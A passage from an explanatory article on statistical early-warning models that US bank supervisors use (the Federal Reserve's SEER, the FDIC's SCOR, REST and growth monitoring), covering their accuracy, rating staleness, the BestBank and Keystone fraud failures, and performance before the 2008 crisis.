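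The composite rating has an even larger effect. A bank with the same accounts but a rating of 1 and no complaint about management would have a probability of only 4.4 percent. Both examiner inputs were statistically significant in all six versions of the model that Gilbert and colleagues estimated for different years, and the weight on bad management stayed between 0.405 and 0.515. Examiners' judgments are therefore among the strongest inputs to a model used to monitor banks between examinations.

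This is somewhat circular. An examiner who has given management a 3 already has doubts about the bank, and the outcome the model predicts is another examiner's opinion. Part of the effect may be examiners acting on doubts they or their colleagues had already recorded. But ratings also help to explain bank failures, and a failure is a much more objective outcome than a rating. Wheelock and Wilson (2005) found this in *The Contribution of On‐Site Examination Ratings to an Empirical Model of Bank Failures*, using a model of how long banks survive.

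With weights estimated on the downgrades of 1995 and 1996, the same invented bank's probability of a downgrade is about 2.5 percent instead of 14 (or about 7 percent with the bad management rating). Most of the drop comes from the constant and the weight on size, which went from slightly positive to strongly negative. The newer figure fits its period better, because by then only 2 or 3 percent of 2-rated banks fell to unsatisfactory each year. But an analyst who saw the drop might conclude that the bank had become safer, even though its accounts had not changed.

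### How to read a power curve

Gilbert and colleagues compared three models with different outputs: a probability of downgrade, a probability of failure and an estimated rating. Because these outputs can't be compared directly, they used each model to rank the banks rated 1 or 2 from riskiest to safest, then checked which ranking placed the banks that were later downgraded closer to the top.

A *power curve* shows how well such a list predicts downgrades. It plots the percentage of downgrades missed against the percentage of sound banks wrongly flagged, as the model flags one bank at a time from the top of the list. With no banks flagged, the model misses every downgrade and raises no false alarms. Each newly flagged bank lowers the first percentage if examiners later downgraded it and raises the second if they did not. Once the model has flagged every bank, it has missed no downgrades but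 has wrongly flagged every sound bank.

Take ten banks, of which examiners later downgrade two, and suppose the model ranked those two first and fourth:

1. Flagging the first bank reduces missed downgrades from 100 percent to 50.
2. Flagging the second and third adds two false alarms among eight sound banks, or 25 percent.
3. Flagging the fourth reduces missed downgrades to zero.
4. The remaining six flags add only false alarms.

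If missed downgrades are on the vertical axis and false alarms on the horizontal axis, the area under the curve is 50 percent of the height times 25 percent of the width, or 12.5 percent of the plot's total area. A smaller area is better, since a perfect list has an area of zero and a random one averages 50 percent.

The area is also the chance that the model rated a randomly chosen downgraded bank as safer than a randomly chosen bank that stayed sound. The ten banks form 16 such pairs, and the model ranked two of them in the wrong order, which is again 12.5 percent.

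False alarms here are a percentage of the banks that stayed sound, not of the banks flagged. (A note under the published charts divides both errors by all 1- and 2-rated banks, but a curve that runs from 100 percent missed to zero cannot have been drawn that way.)

### A narrow win for the new model

Each test made its predictions using only information that supervisors could have had at the time. For example, Gilbert and colleagues estimated the downgrade model's weights from the 1989 reports and the downgrades of 1990 and 1991. They then applied those weights to the year-end 1991 reports and checked the resulting list against the downgrades of 1992 and 1993. They did this for six overlapping two-year periods. Estimates from SEER's rating model were not available for the first two periods, so that model has only four results.

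Area under the power curve, in percent:

| Downgrades in | SEER risk rank | SEER rating | Downgrade model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–93 | 22.06 | – | 21.01 |
| 1993–94 | 25.54 | – | 22.64 |
| 1994–95 | 26.59 | 21.88 | 22.31 |
| 1995–96 | 21.45 | 22.13 | 17.40 |
| 1996–97 | 19.09 | 19.35 | 15.14 |
| 1997–98 | 24.62 | 20.30 | 19.08 |
| Mean of all available tests | 23.23 | 20.92 | 19.60 |
| Mean of the last four tests | 22.94 | 20.92 | 18.48 |

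All three models did far better than the 50 percent expected from chance. Given one bank heading for a downgrade and one that would stay sound, each model would correctly identify the bank heading for a downgrade nearly four times in five. The downgrade model did slightly better than the other two. The averages over all available tests put its lead over the rating model at 1.3 points, but this understates the gap because the rating model's average excludes two difficult periods. Over the four periods that all three models share, the lead is about 2.4 points.

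The data gave the winning model an advantage, though. Banks' corrections to their Call Reports after an examination tend to be especially large for the fourth quarter, because banks like to look their best at the end of the year. Every test used fourth-quarter reports, and the downgrade and risk rank models used the corrected versions, which supervisors would not have had at the time. Gunther and Moore (2000), cited by Gilbert and colleagues, found that models estimated on corrected data outperform those estimated on the original reports.

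SEER's rating model, by contrast, was at a disadvantage because its weights were estimated on the original reports. The risk rank model was also at a disadvantage because its weights had been frozen since 1991. It trailed the downgrade model by about 1 point in the earliest test and 5.5 points in the last. Six overlapping tests provide only suggestive evidence, but a larger gap in the later test is what one would expect if the weights were becoming outdated.

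Gilbert and colleagues concluded that the three models predicted downgrades about equally well and that a special downgrade model would add little in calm times. They thought it might be more useful in a turbulent period, especially early in a downturn, when downgrades rise before failures do. They could not test this because their data covered years of economic expansion. Choosing the inputs afresh each year made almost no difference. Forecasting only one quarter ahead did help, reducing the average areas to 15.28 percent for the downgrade model, 20.01 for the risk rank and 16.37 for the rating model.

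The whole curve is a generous test because much of it covers lists too long for anyone to review. When Gilbert and colleagues counted only the area where false alarms were below 20 percent, the three models were even closer together, at 11.33 percent of the box for the downgrade model, 12.14 for the risk rank and 11.76 for the rating model. A random list would score 18. Dividing each area by the 20 percent width gives the average share of downgrades missed in this range, which was 57, 61 and 59 percent respectively.

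Even a 20 percent false-positive rate would produce a very long watch list. In 1996 examiners downgraded 126 of the 7,747 banks that had been rated 1 or 2. Wrongly flagging a fifth of the others would put about 1,500 healthy banks on the list. If the list also caught all 126 downgrades, fewer than 8 percent of its flags would be correct. A real list would have to be much shorter, so it would miss more downgrades.

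Downgrades are harder to predict than failures. On the data used to estimate it, the risk rank model explained about 63 percent of the variation in whether banks failed, while the downgrade model explained 15 to 22 percent of the variation in whether examiners downgraded them. A bank close to failure usually has very poor financial ratios, but a bank about to be downgraded from a rating of 2 to a 3 may have ratios much like any other bank's.

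### How fast a rating goes stale

Because old ratings are such a strong input, it matters how long they stay useful. Two pairs of economists estimated this in the 1990s and got quite different numbers.

Cole and Gunther found in *Predicting Bank Failures* (1998) that a model predicts failure better than a rating once the rating is more than one or two quarters old. According to the earlier version of the study, they built a probit with seven Call Report ratios, much like SEER's risk rank model, and estimated it on year-end 1985 reports and the failures that followed. They then used it to rank 9,880 banks by their year-end 1987 reports.

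For comparison, Cole and Gunther made a second list that ranked the same banks by composite rating, breaking ties by the average of the component ratings. They then counted how many of the 244 banks that failed between April 1988 and March 1990 each list had placed in its worst tenth. They started with only the banks that had the newest ratings, then added banks with progressively older ones.

| Banks included, by the date of the data behind their rating | Banks | Failures caught by ratings | Failures caught by model |
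|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 1987 only | 2,254 | 89% | 87% |
| Third quarter or later | 4,529 | 88% | 87% |
| Second quarter or later | 6,358 | 78% | 85% |
| First quarter or later | 7,872 | 73% | 86% |
| All banks | 9,880 | 74% | 88% |
| *1986 or earlier only* | *2,008* | *59%* | *95%* |

The two lists perform about equally well when the ratings are fresh. The model does better once the group includes ratings that are three quarters old, and far better for the banks with the oldest ratings. Cole and Gunther got similar results for other two-year periods between 1988 and 1992.

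The near tie at the top of the table understates what examiners contribute. The model uses figures that the examination has just corrected, so part of its success with recently examined banks comes from the examiners' work.

The comparison also puts the ratings at a slight disadvantage. They were never meant to forecast failure, and they have only five grades, so Cole and Gunther had to devise their own rule for ranking banks with the same grade. The agencies had also waited longest to examine banks they believed to be sound, so the oldest ratings probably varied less.

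The worst tenth of the 9,880 banks, which the model flagged, was 988 banks. These included about 215 of the banks that failed, or 88 percent of all failures, so only about 22 percent of the flags were correct. That is very good for a two-year forecast of failure, since only 2.5 percent of all the banks failed.

Hirtle and Lopez (1999), in *Supervisory Information and the Frequency of Bank Examinations*, asked how long an old rating can still improve a model's estimate of the next rating. Using ratings from about 49,000 full examinations between 1989 and 1995, they built two models. The first, based on FIMS, used Call Reports but no previous rating. The second added the bank's last composite rating, with a separate weight for each of 15 ranges of the rating's age. If the second model forecasts better, the old rating must still contain information that the Call Reports do not.

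They estimated both models on one year's examinations and forecast the next year's. Each forecast consisted of five probabilities, and they scored it by how much probability it had given to the rating that examiners then assigned:

score = −ln(probability given to the actual rating), averaged over all banks

A forecast that gave the actual rating a 30 percent chance scores 1.20, and one that gave it 50 percent scores 0.69, so lower is better here too.

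In the early years, when many banks were in trouble, a bank's last rating improved forecasts until it was six or seven quarters old. After 1991, it helped for ten to twelve quarters. For banks last rated 3, 4 or 5, the rating stopped helping after three to six quarters. Adding ratings more than three years old made the forecasts worse in most years.

In the 1990 forecasts, for banks with ratings up to six quarters old, the model that included the old rating predicted about 75 percent of the new ratings correctly, compared with 67 percent for the model without it. For banks with older ratings, both models were right only about 40 percent of the time. The second model's decline is odd, because it had no stale rating to distort its forecasts. Perhaps those banks' Call Reports had gone uncorrected for too long. But Cole and Gunther's model performed best on banks with old ratings, so there may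 be another explanation.

These results could be biased if supervisors examine banks sooner when they suspect that something has changed. The banks with old ratings would then be the stable ones, and ratings would seem to stay useful for longer than they do. Hirtle and Lopez replaced the actual time between examinations with an estimate based on changes in a bank's accounts, which should remove most of this effect, and got nearly the same results.

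Cole and Gunther find that an examination rating stays useful for six months, and Hirtle and Lopez find that it does so for a year and a half to three years. These findings are compatible. A nine-month-old rating is a worse guide to failure than a good model, but adding the rating to the model can still improve its predictions. Cole and Gunther also study bank failures, while Hirtle and Lopez study later ratings. Because ratings tend to persist from one examination to the next, an old rating looks more useful for predicting a new rating than for predicting a failure.

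Hirtle and Lopez describe their range as an upper limit, when the old rating has no value left, and they recommend examining banks before then. They consider the annual examinations required since 1991 reasonable. The 18-month cycle for smaller banks equals six quarters, the lower end of their range. In a bad year, a smaller bank's last rating could therefore stop being useful to the model just as its next examination came due.

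### Why the screens survived

Estimated models beat screens in the Federal Reserve's own test of FIMS, and Gilbert and colleagues report the same result in a 1999 comparison. Screens stayed in use anyway because, as Gilbert and colleagues point out, supervisors can add a screen quickly when they see a new risk, while a model can't account for the risk until it has done enough damage to measure.

If banks start making a new kind of loan that worries an experienced supervisor, she can list every bank with more than 10 percent of its assets in such loans as soon as the data are in. Before statisticians can give the same ratio a weight in a model, they need a good number of banks that made the loans and then got into trouble, and more banks after that for an out-of-sample test. If the loans take three years to go bad, the ratio will enter the model too late to help with the first wave of troubled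 banks.

The drawback is that nobody knows how accurate a new screen is. The supervisor's 10 percent is a guess, and she may be wrong about the loans. Screens are therefore useful alongside a model but a poor replacement for one, and the Federal Reserve used them alongside its own. In its 2006 letter, it told staff that they would receive extra screens with the model results each quarter. Staff could also put banks on the watch list for reasons the model did not cover, such as rapid growth or a significant change in the mix of business.

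By then the Federal Reserve had decided that SEER needed replacing. It explained that new laws, financial innovation and changing business practices had substantially affected what banks did since it introduced the models. Starting with the Call Reports for December 2005, it switched to a successor, SR-SABR, which included new models of rating changes. It kept SEER's failure model as one component, with weights still estimated on the banks that had failed in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

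## The FDIC's SCOR model and its accuracy up to 2002

The FDIC adopted a statistical model several years after the Federal Reserve did. Like SEER's rating model, SCOR (Statistical CAMELS Off-site Rating) predicts the rating that examiners will give a bank at its next examination. SEER's model also used the examiners' last ratings, but SCOR uses only the Call Report, so its record shows how well a bank's reported numbers alone can predict its rating.

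SCOR replaced CAEL, the formula whose weights a group of experienced examiners had chosen. Updating CAEL would have meant bringing together another group, and its layers of weights made it hard for staff to see why a bank had scored badly. Collier and colleagues, all FDIC staff, report that SCOR caught more downgrades than CAEL in almost every period they tested, and that more of its flags were correct.

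### How SCOR makes a forecast

SCOR compares the past year's examination ratings with the accounts that banks had filed a year earlier. It then assumes that the same relationship will hold for the coming year. To make a forecast from the Call Reports of June 2003, the FDIC goes through four steps:

1. It takes the ratings that examiners gave from July 2002 to June 2003, along with the same banks' ratios from June 2002.
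2. A computer finds the weights on 12 ratios that best explain those ratings. It drops any ratio that has no consistent relationship with them.
3. It applies the weights to each bank's ratios for June 2003 to get a score.
4. It turns the score into five probabilities, one for each possible rating.

The FDIC repeats this process every quarter, so forecasts don't depend on old data as they did with SEER's frozen failure model. The weights still lag by about a year, so if examiners start giving worse ratings because they are finding careless lending, SCOR's ratings will not reflect the change until the following year.

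The changing weights also make scores harder to compare over time. The median bank's SCOR rating worsened from 1.52 in 1998 to 1.71 at the end of 2001. To find out why, FDIC staff rated the 2001 banks with the 1998 weights and the 1998 banks with the 2001 weights. About half of the change came from the banks' ratios and half from the weights. Collier and colleagues suggest that examiners had become more worried about things the ratios don't measure, such as underwriting.

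The developers chose the inputs by reading earlier research, talking to examiners and testing alternatives. An early version had 13 ratios, including dividends. The developers removed dividends because supervisors often restrict them at troubled banks, so low dividends may only show that supervisors have already noticed a problem. They also tried loan growth and average salaries, but no other set of inputs gave consistently better forecasts.

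The FDIC has published the list of SCOR's inputs but not their weights. O'Keefe and Wilcox, in *How Has Bank Supervision Performed And How Might It Be Improved?*, note that the details of regulators' early warning models have not been public. Outsiders therefore cannot check SCOR's reported results independently and have to trust the FDIC's counts.

### The FDIC's example bank

Collier and colleagues give the results for an invented bank. The last column multiplies each rating by its probability:

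| Rating at the next examination | Probability | Rating × probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.032 |
| 2 | 55.0% | 1.100 |
| 3 | 36.5% | 1.095 |
| 4 | 4.9% | 0.196 |
| 5 | 0.4% | 0.020 |
| **Total** | **100%** | **2.44** |

If the bank is now rated 1 or 2, its probability of a downgrade is 41.8 percent, the sum of the probabilities for ratings 3, 4 and 5. Its SCOR rating is 2.44, the total of the last column. This is the same kind of weighted average that SEER's rating model used.

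The bank will most likely get a 2. SCOR flags it anyway, because its downgrade probability is above the FDIC's threshold of 35 percent.

The FDIC set the threshold at 35 percent because case managers have limited time. It was 30 percent when SCOR came into use, but by 2001 the economy was weakening, more banks were getting poor scores, and staff had too many reviews to do, so the FDIC raised it. A bank with a 32 percent chance of a downgrade would have gone on the list in 1999 but not after the change. Collier and colleagues say the FDIC could easily move the threshold again if a recession produced too many flags. That would keep the workload manageable, but a bank would need a higher chance of a downgrade to be flagged, at a time when more banks were in trouble.

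### Finding the ratios behind a score

A case manager who has to review a bank needs to know what is wrong with it. SCOR helps by comparing the bank with a "median-2" bank, an imaginary bank that has the median value of each ratio among banks recently rated 2. It then works out how much each ratio contributes to the gap between the two scores:

share of the gap = weight × (bank's ratio − median ratio) ÷ (the same product summed over all 12 ratios)

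For the example bank, the results are as follows, from the largest share to the smallest, with all ratios in percent of assets:

| Ratio | Median-2 bank | Example bank | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income before taxes | 1.38 | 0.10 | 29.13% |
| Loans not accruing interest | 0.23 | 1.51 | 28.05% |
| Loans 30 to 89 days late | 0.75 | 2.23 | 18.56% |
| Loans at least 90 days late | 0.10 | 0.89 | 10.27% |
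| Foreclosed property | 0.00 | 0.45 | 9.31% |
| Volatile funding | 14.13 | 25.31 | 5.24% |
| Write-offs | 0.13 | 1.18 | 4.66% |
| Liquid assets | 32.34 | 28.16 | 1.95% |
| Loan-loss reserves | 0.80 | 1.31 | 0 |
| Provisions for losses | 0.18 | 1.28 | 0 |
| Loans and long-term securities | 71.29 | 68.79 | 0 |
| Equity | 9.31 | 13.59 | −7.16% |
| **SCOR rating** | **1.60** | **2.44** | |

Most of the gap comes from bad loans and low earnings, which Collier and colleagues say is typical of the banks SCOR flags. Equity has a negative share because the example bank has more of it than the median-2 bank. Reserves have a share of zero because they showed no consistent link to ratings. A bank may hold large reserves because it is cautious or because it expects large losses.

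These figures also give a rough estimate of what would have kept the bank off the list. Suppose SCOR has the standard form for ordered ratings, in which each bank gets one score and a cut-off separates each rating from the next. Then the median-2 bank has about a 3 percent chance of a downgrade. If the example bank earned as much as the median-2 bank and nothing else changed, its chance would fall from 42 percent to about 22 percent, well below the threshold. If it instead lost only its extra equity, its chance would rise only to about 47 percent. One percentage point of income counts for about 14 times as much as one percentage point of equity.

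A bank that reports high profits and few bad loans will therefore get a good score almost regardless of its other ratios, which works well as long as the profits are real.

### Why SCOR ignores past ratings

Some early versions of SCOR included a bank's current rating. That rating is the best single predictor of the next one, since almost all banks rated 2 get another 2. It also reflects internal controls and other qualities that tend to persist but don't show up in a bank's accounts. Without it, SCOR can't tell banks rated 1 from banks rated 2, because their finances are very similar.

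The developers left out past ratings partly because including them pulled the forecasts towards whole numbers. A forecast of 2.05 was common, but one of 2.40 was rare. Collier and colleagues think that banks rated 2 actually range from nearly a 1 to nearly a 3, and a model that gives them all about the same score hides the weak ones. Examiners also distrusted a model that forecast ratings from past ratings, because it would mostly predict no change.

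The most important reason was that SCOR did slightly better at forecasting recent downgrades without past ratings. But the difference was not statistically significant.

This seems to conflict with the downgrade model of Gilbert and colleagues, in which examiners' past judgments were among the strongest inputs, but the two models use ratings differently. Gilbert and colleagues estimated their model only on banks rated 1 or 2, where a past rating can help pick out the weaker banks. The FDIC wants SCOR to find the same kind of downgrade, but SCOR forecasts all five ratings for banks of every rating. In such a model, much of a past rating's predictive power comes from banks keeping the same rating, which is little help in finding the few 2-rated banks about to become 3s. The FDIC also tested past ratings in only one kind of model, so its result is weak evidence that they are useless for predicting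 downgrades.

### The record from 1986 to 2002

Collier and colleagues tested SCOR on the Call Reports of 1986 to 2002 by comparing its flags with the results of examinations four to six months later. For most of those years this shows what SCOR would have done, since the FDIC was still using CAEL. A selection of years, with totals for two longer periods:

| Call Reports from | Examined | Downgraded | Flagged | Flagged and downgraded | Share caught | Share of flags correct | Base rate |
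|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 6,465 | 1,038 | 1,800 | 760 | 73% | 42% | 16.1% |
| 1990 | 7,098 | 894 | 988 | 490 | 55% | 50% | 12.6% |
| 1992 | 9,403 | 348 | 727 | 164 | 47% | 23% | 3.7% |
| 1995 | 8,961 | 153 | 108 | 19 | 12% | 18% | 1.7% |
| 1998 | 6,805 | 232 | 82 | 26 | 11% | 32% | 3.4% |
| 2001 | 6,623 | 312 | 196 | 56 | 18% | 29% | 4.7% |
| **1986–92** | **51,587** | **5,045** | **7,255** | **2,858** | **57%** | **39%** | **9.8%** |
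| **1993–2002** | **74,918** | **2,117** | **1,367** | **338** | **16%** | **25%** | **2.8%** |

From 1993 on, SCOR missed about five out of six downgrades, and about three out of four of its flags were false alarms. Collier and colleagues report that about 27 percent of flags since 1993 were correct, but their yearly counts give 24.7 percent. The 27 percent figure matches the counts for 1994 to 2002, so they may have left out 1993. In their conclusion, they say forecasts of a downgrade were wrong about 75 percent of the time, which agrees with the counts.

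Even so, a flag from SCOR was about nine times as likely to be correct as a random one. Flags were still informative more than a year later. Examiners downgraded 18.8 percent of the flagged banks they examined 16 to 18 months after the report, compared with 2.6 percent of all banks examined in that period. The false alarms also had some basis. Collier and colleagues say that case managers almost always found noticeable weaknesses at flagged banks, although these were often too minor to justify an examination.

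The record may flatter the model a little, since the developers ran the same kind of test repeatedly while they were choosing its inputs.

### Why the model caught fewer downgrades

Collier and colleagues think SCOR became less accurate because the reasons for downgrades changed. In a recession, examiners downgrade many banks because borrowers stop paying, which shows up in the banks' financial ratios. In good times, examiners are more likely to downgrade a bank for weak internal controls or careless lending, which may not affect its accounts for years. The 2001 recession mostly affected larger banks, so it did little to restore the earlier pattern.

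This is probably right, but the counts suggest that SCOR's fixed threshold was also a cause. When banks are healthy, few of them reach the 35 percent downgrade probability needed for a flag. SCOR flagged 28 percent of the banks examined on the 1986 reports and only 1.2 percent of those on the 1998 reports. With 82 flags and 232 downgrades in 1998, it could have caught at most 35 percent of the downgrades.

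Similar numbers of downgrades followed the reports of 1992 and 2001 (348 and 312). SCOR caught nearly three times as many in 1992 as in 2001, but it also raised nearly four times as many flags, and a slightly smaller share of its flags were correct. A lower threshold in 2001 would have caught more downgrades but also raised more false alarms. Collier and colleagues don't report how many more of each, so the table can't show how much worse the model had become at ranking banks.

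SCOR's probabilities were too high for the banks it flagged. It gave each of them at least a 35 percent chance of a downgrade, so more than 35 percent should have been downgraded. From 1986 to 1992, 39 percent were, but from 1993 on, only 25 percent were. Part of the reason may be that SCOR leaves out past ratings. Many banks with bad ratios already have a rating of 3 or worse. One that still has a 2 may have convinced examiners that it is stronger than its accounts suggest, and SCOR cannot allow for that.

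The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Statistical CAMELS Offsite Rating Review Program for FDIC-Supervised Banks* (2002) gives better evidence for Collier and colleagues' explanation, because the auditors read the files of banks that SCOR had missed. They looked at 94 banks that examiners had downgraded between October 1998 and October 2000. SCOR had flagged 27 of them, or 29 percent. That is more than the yearly table would suggest, but the auditors counted flags from any quarter between a bank's previous examination and the one that led to its downgrade, the threshold was still 30 percent, and the banks were not a random sample.

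Of the 67 banks that SCOR missed, 16 had fallen by two or three grades. Eight of these went straight from a 2 to a 4, and three from a 1 to a 4. In all 16 cases the auditors found both management problems and inaccurate Call Reports. Several banks had failed to recognise their bad loans, which made their earnings and capital look better than they were. Once examiners corrected the figures, the banks' finances justified the downgrade. So weak management sometimes made the ratios themselves wrong, as well as causing problems that the ratios did not yet show.

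### Forecasting the management rating

SCOR forecasts all six CAMELS component ratings, including management, from the same 12 ratios and by the same method as the composite rating. CAEL had left management out because no ratio could readily measure it, and several financial analysts questioned the FDIC's decision to include it in SCOR.

Collier and colleagues reply that everything in a Call Report provides some information about the bank's managers. Many late loans, for example, may mean that managers approved loans they should have refused. The other component ratings also depend on information missing from the Call Report, such as the examiners' classification of problem loans. Examiners tend to give poor management ratings to banks with low earnings, low reserves and many late loans, and SCOR uses this pattern to forecast the rating. The management forecasts are less accurate than some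 of the others, but they lose less accuracy at longer range, and they help to predict downgrades of the composite rating.

The defence shows that bad management and bad ratios often go together, but not that SCOR can find a badly managed bank whose ratios still look good, which is where a warning would be most useful. Examiners lowered the management rating at all 16 banks in the audit, by at least two grades at 13 of them, and SCOR had flagged none of the 16.

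### BestBank and Keystone

Collier and colleagues say that SCOR gave "extremely good ratings" to both BestBank and the First National Bank of Keystone, two banks whose failures in the late 1990s were expensive.

In 1996, BestBank, in Boulder, Colorado, began funding credit cards for people with poor credit histories. A separate company, Century Financial Group, ran the programme and collected the payments. Each card had a limit of $600 and came with an immediate charge of $543, mostly for membership of a travel club. The bank's assets grew from $42 million in mid-1996 to $314 million when it closed two years later, according to *Material Loss Review* (Loewenstein, 1999), an FDIC inquiry into the failure.

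Century had agreed to buy back accounts that fell behind. But Century itself reported which accounts were behind, according to *Causes of BestBank's Failure and the Resulting Material Loss*, another part of the inquiry. It put $20 credits on 368,892 delinquent accounts, about three quarters of the active total, although the customers had paid nothing. This made the accounts look current, so Century did not have to buy them back.

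This made BestBank look healthy on the ratios that count most in SCOR. Few of its loans appeared to be late, its fee income was high, and its capital ratios met the regulatory standards. Its accounts also showed extraordinary growth, but SCOR's developers had tried growth as an input and left it out. The FDIC adopted SCOR only in late 1998, after BestBank had closed, so the bank's good rating presumably came from a test.

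Examiners had become suspicious of the low delinquency rates well before the bank closed, but bank officials obstructed them, and the FDIC believed it had no legal power to examine Century. In 1998, examiners investigated customer complaints about improper credits on their accounts and finally got access to the records of Century's data processor. They found losses of $134 million, and Colorado closed the bank on July 23. FDIC chairman Tanoue (2000), in *Recent Bank Failures and Regulatory Initiatives*, put the cost to the insurance fund at $232 million, or 73 percent of the bank's assets.

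Keystone, a small-town bank in West Virginia, made risky home equity loans, packaged them and sold them to investors. American Banker had once called it the most profitable community bank in the country (Los Angeles Times, 1999). Hawke (2000), then head of the OCC, told Congress that the bank had $1.1 billion of assets on its books when it closed on September 1, 1999, but that this included $515 million of loans it did not own. The OCC discovered this by checking directly with the companies that serviced the loans. The FDIC estimated that the failure could cost the insurance fund $750 million. According to Bank Director's *The Collapse of Keystone*, investigators concluded that the bank had been insolvent for nearly three years.

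Collier and colleagues cite both cases as proof that SCOR "can never be a substitute for full-scope examinations", because examiners uncovered the frauds. They describe SCOR as a complement to examinations.

The argument is sound, but the examiners took a long time to expose the fraud. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2000) notes that the OCC examined Keystone every year from 1992 and repeatedly found unsafe practices, but its enforcement actions did little to change them. Auditors had given both banks clean reports, according to Tanoue. In each case, examiners exposed the fraud only when they checked the bank's figures against another company's records. An examination that relies on the bank's own books can miss fraud for much the same reason a model can.

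Fraud also accounts for a larger share of failures in good times, because fewer banks fail for other reasons. In a study cited by Tanoue, the FDIC attributed 57 of 67 bank failures from 1960 to 1974, a prosperous period, to self-serving loans, embezzlement or manipulation by insiders. In an OCC study of national banks that failed from 1979 to 1987, fraud was a significant factor in only 11 percent of failures. The studies defined the problem differently, but the gap is large. A model that relies on honest accounts will therefore be least useful for predicting failures when failures are rare.

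After the losses at BestBank and Keystone, the agencies added screens for well-rated banks that combined rapid growth with risky assets or recent changes in their business. In tests on past data, these screens flagged several recent failures and near-failures that other systems had missed. The results are encouraging, but the screens were likely to do well in these tests because the agencies had just studied what recently troubled banks had in common.

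### Slow reviews and little follow-up

A correct flag is useful only if someone acts on it. The FDIC Office of Inspector General found that case managers marked only 5 of the 27 flagged banks in its sample as a concern needing follow-up. For three of the five, the follow-up was to wait for an examination already scheduled. For the other two, it was to see whether SCOR flagged the bank again and to telephone the bank the next quarter.

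Case managers told the auditors that they usually knew about a bank's problems before SCOR flagged it. The files partly support this, since the previous examination had identified management problems at 22 of the 27 banks. But the case managers did not recommend a visit to any of those 22. The auditors thought a known management problem combined with a new flag should have been a strong reason to visit.

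The reviews were also slow. For a Call Report dated March 31, the list of flagged banks came out around May 15, and case managers had until August 15 to finish. The analysis took a day or two, but case managers finished on average 70 days after the list appeared. The FDIC had carried over the three-month limit from CAEL. By the time a review was complete, examiners had often just visited the bank or were about to, which gave the case manager an easy reason not to act.

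The FDIC disputed that follow-up was rare, and the auditors accepted that waiting for an examination was often reasonable. The agency kept SCOR, calling it one of the best models that regulators had, but agreed to cut the time allowed for reviews from 75 days to 45 after the data became final. The data took 60 days to become final, so a review could still finish 105 days after the end of the quarter, compared with an average of just over 110 days in the auditors' sample.

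## How the models performed before and during the 2008 banking crisis

In the early 2000s, most of what modellers knew about failing banks came from the failures of the 1980s and early 1990s. In January 2005, King and colleagues warned that this knowledge might be out of date. Since 1990, Congress had let banks expand across state lines and into insurance and securities. Banks had also found new sources of borrowed money, and many used software to help decide who got a loan. Because so few banks were failing, supervisors might not find out whether their models still worked until the next crisis.

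Banks that failed from 1995 to 2003 differed from those that failed from 1984 to 1994. Foreclosed property, which had been one of the best predictors of failure, averaged 3.5 percent of assets one quarter before failure in the earlier period and 1.7 percent in the later one. Large certificates of deposit, measured six quarters before failure, fell from 21.3 percent of assets to 13.4 percent. In the earlier period, failing banks had about 4 percentage points more of their assets in commercial real estate loans than other banks did, but this difference had almost disappeared in the later period.

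Earlier causes of bank failure returned in the crisis. *Two Crises* (Davison, 2020) attributes the bank failures of 2008 to 2013 to real estate problems. FDIC testimony to Congress (2013) lists three main factors found by official reviews: rapid growth, too much commercial real estate lending (especially to buy and develop land), and reliance on volatile deposits. Anyone who had rebuilt a failure model on the most recent failures just before the crisis would probably have reduced the weight given to real estate.

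King and colleagues had pointed out that the later period contained only 44 failures, too few for firm conclusions. They were right that the causes of failure can change, but a calm period is weak evidence of what will cause the next wave of failures.

### A stress test built on New England

King and colleagues also wanted more forward-looking tools. SCOR reacts mostly to late loans and low earnings, but two other FDIC tools focused on the risks a bank was taking while its accounts still looked good.

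One was the Real Estate Stress Test, or REST, which the FDIC had run since 1999. Three of its staff describe the test in the FDIC's *Banking Review* (2003). It asks what would happen to a bank if its property market collapsed as New England's did around 1990:

1. The developers took 203 New England commercial banks and their Call Reports for December 1987, when the region was booming.
2. They estimated how each bank's ratios, size, recent growth and mix of loans in 1987 were related to its condition in December 1990. They measured that condition with the 12 ratios that SCOR uses.
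3. For a bank today, the test applies the same relationships to its latest report. This gives the 12 ratios the bank might have three years into a similar collapse.
4. SCOR's formula turns those ratios into a rating from 1 to 5.

Construction loans were the biggest risk. For each extra percentage point of assets that a bank held in construction loans in 1987, its equity in 1990 was lower by about 0.23 percent of assets, other things being equal. A builder usually repays such a loan by selling or refinancing the finished building, so repayment depends on the market at that time.

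FDIC staff describe a hypothetical bank with 12 percent of its assets in construction loans and very few late payments. Examiners rated it 2 and its SCOR rating is 1.51, but its REST rating is 4.86. Construction lending accounts for 81 percent of the gap between this bank and a typical sound one.

They also tested REST on 170 banks in Southern California, which had its own property crisis in the early 1990s. All of these banks had a rating of 1 or 2 in December 1988, and 71 of them later failed or fell to a 4 or 5. REST had flagged 96 of the 170 with a rating of 3.5 or worse, including 50 (70 percent) of those 71. Only 52 percent of its flags were correct, compared with a base rate of 42 percent. REST ratings of 4.5 or above were more informative, as 25 of the 34 banks that received them (74 percent) failed or fell to a 4 or 5.

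These forecasts are conditional, as the developers emphasise. REST identifies banks that would suffer if property prices collapsed, but it does not estimate how likely a collapse is. Like any model that relies on Call Reports, it cannot distinguish careful construction lenders from careless ones.

### What the test showed in 2003

Using Call Reports from December 2002, REST rated 1,246 of 8,822 banks and savings institutions 4.5 or worse. The share was 36 percent in the FDIC's San Francisco region, 29 percent in its Atlanta region, and less than 10 percent in the rest of the country. Arizona had the highest share of any state, at 64 percent, followed by Nevada at 53 percent. In the Atlanta metropolitan area, 64 of the 76 institutions received a rating of 4.5 or worse.

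The FDIC staff said that these property markets seemed healthy and did not predict a crisis, but they said examiners should check whether banks there had protected themselves. Five years later, real estate lending was central to the bank failures, so the test had drawn attention to the right kind of risk.

It is much less clear how well REST picked out individual banks. There seems to be no published follow-up of the 1,246 institutions, so outsiders can't tell how many of them failed or how many failed banks had good REST ratings.

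### Watching for fast growth

The FDIC's other forward-looking tool, the Growth Monitoring System (GMS), began in the mid-1980s as a ranking of fast-growing banks. In 2000 the FDIC replaced the original version with a logit model that estimates which sound banks will have an unsatisfactory rating three years later. Loan growth and reliance on *noncore funding* affect the result most. Noncore funding is money from outside a bank's regular depositors, such as deposits bought through brokers.

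King and colleagues give two reasons to worry about such banks. A bank that grows quickly has to find new borrowers, many of whom other banks will have turned down. Also, when a bank's capital is running low, its owners have little left to lose and may gamble on risky loans. Brokered deposits make this easier because the FDIC insures them, so depositors have little reason to ask how safe the bank is.

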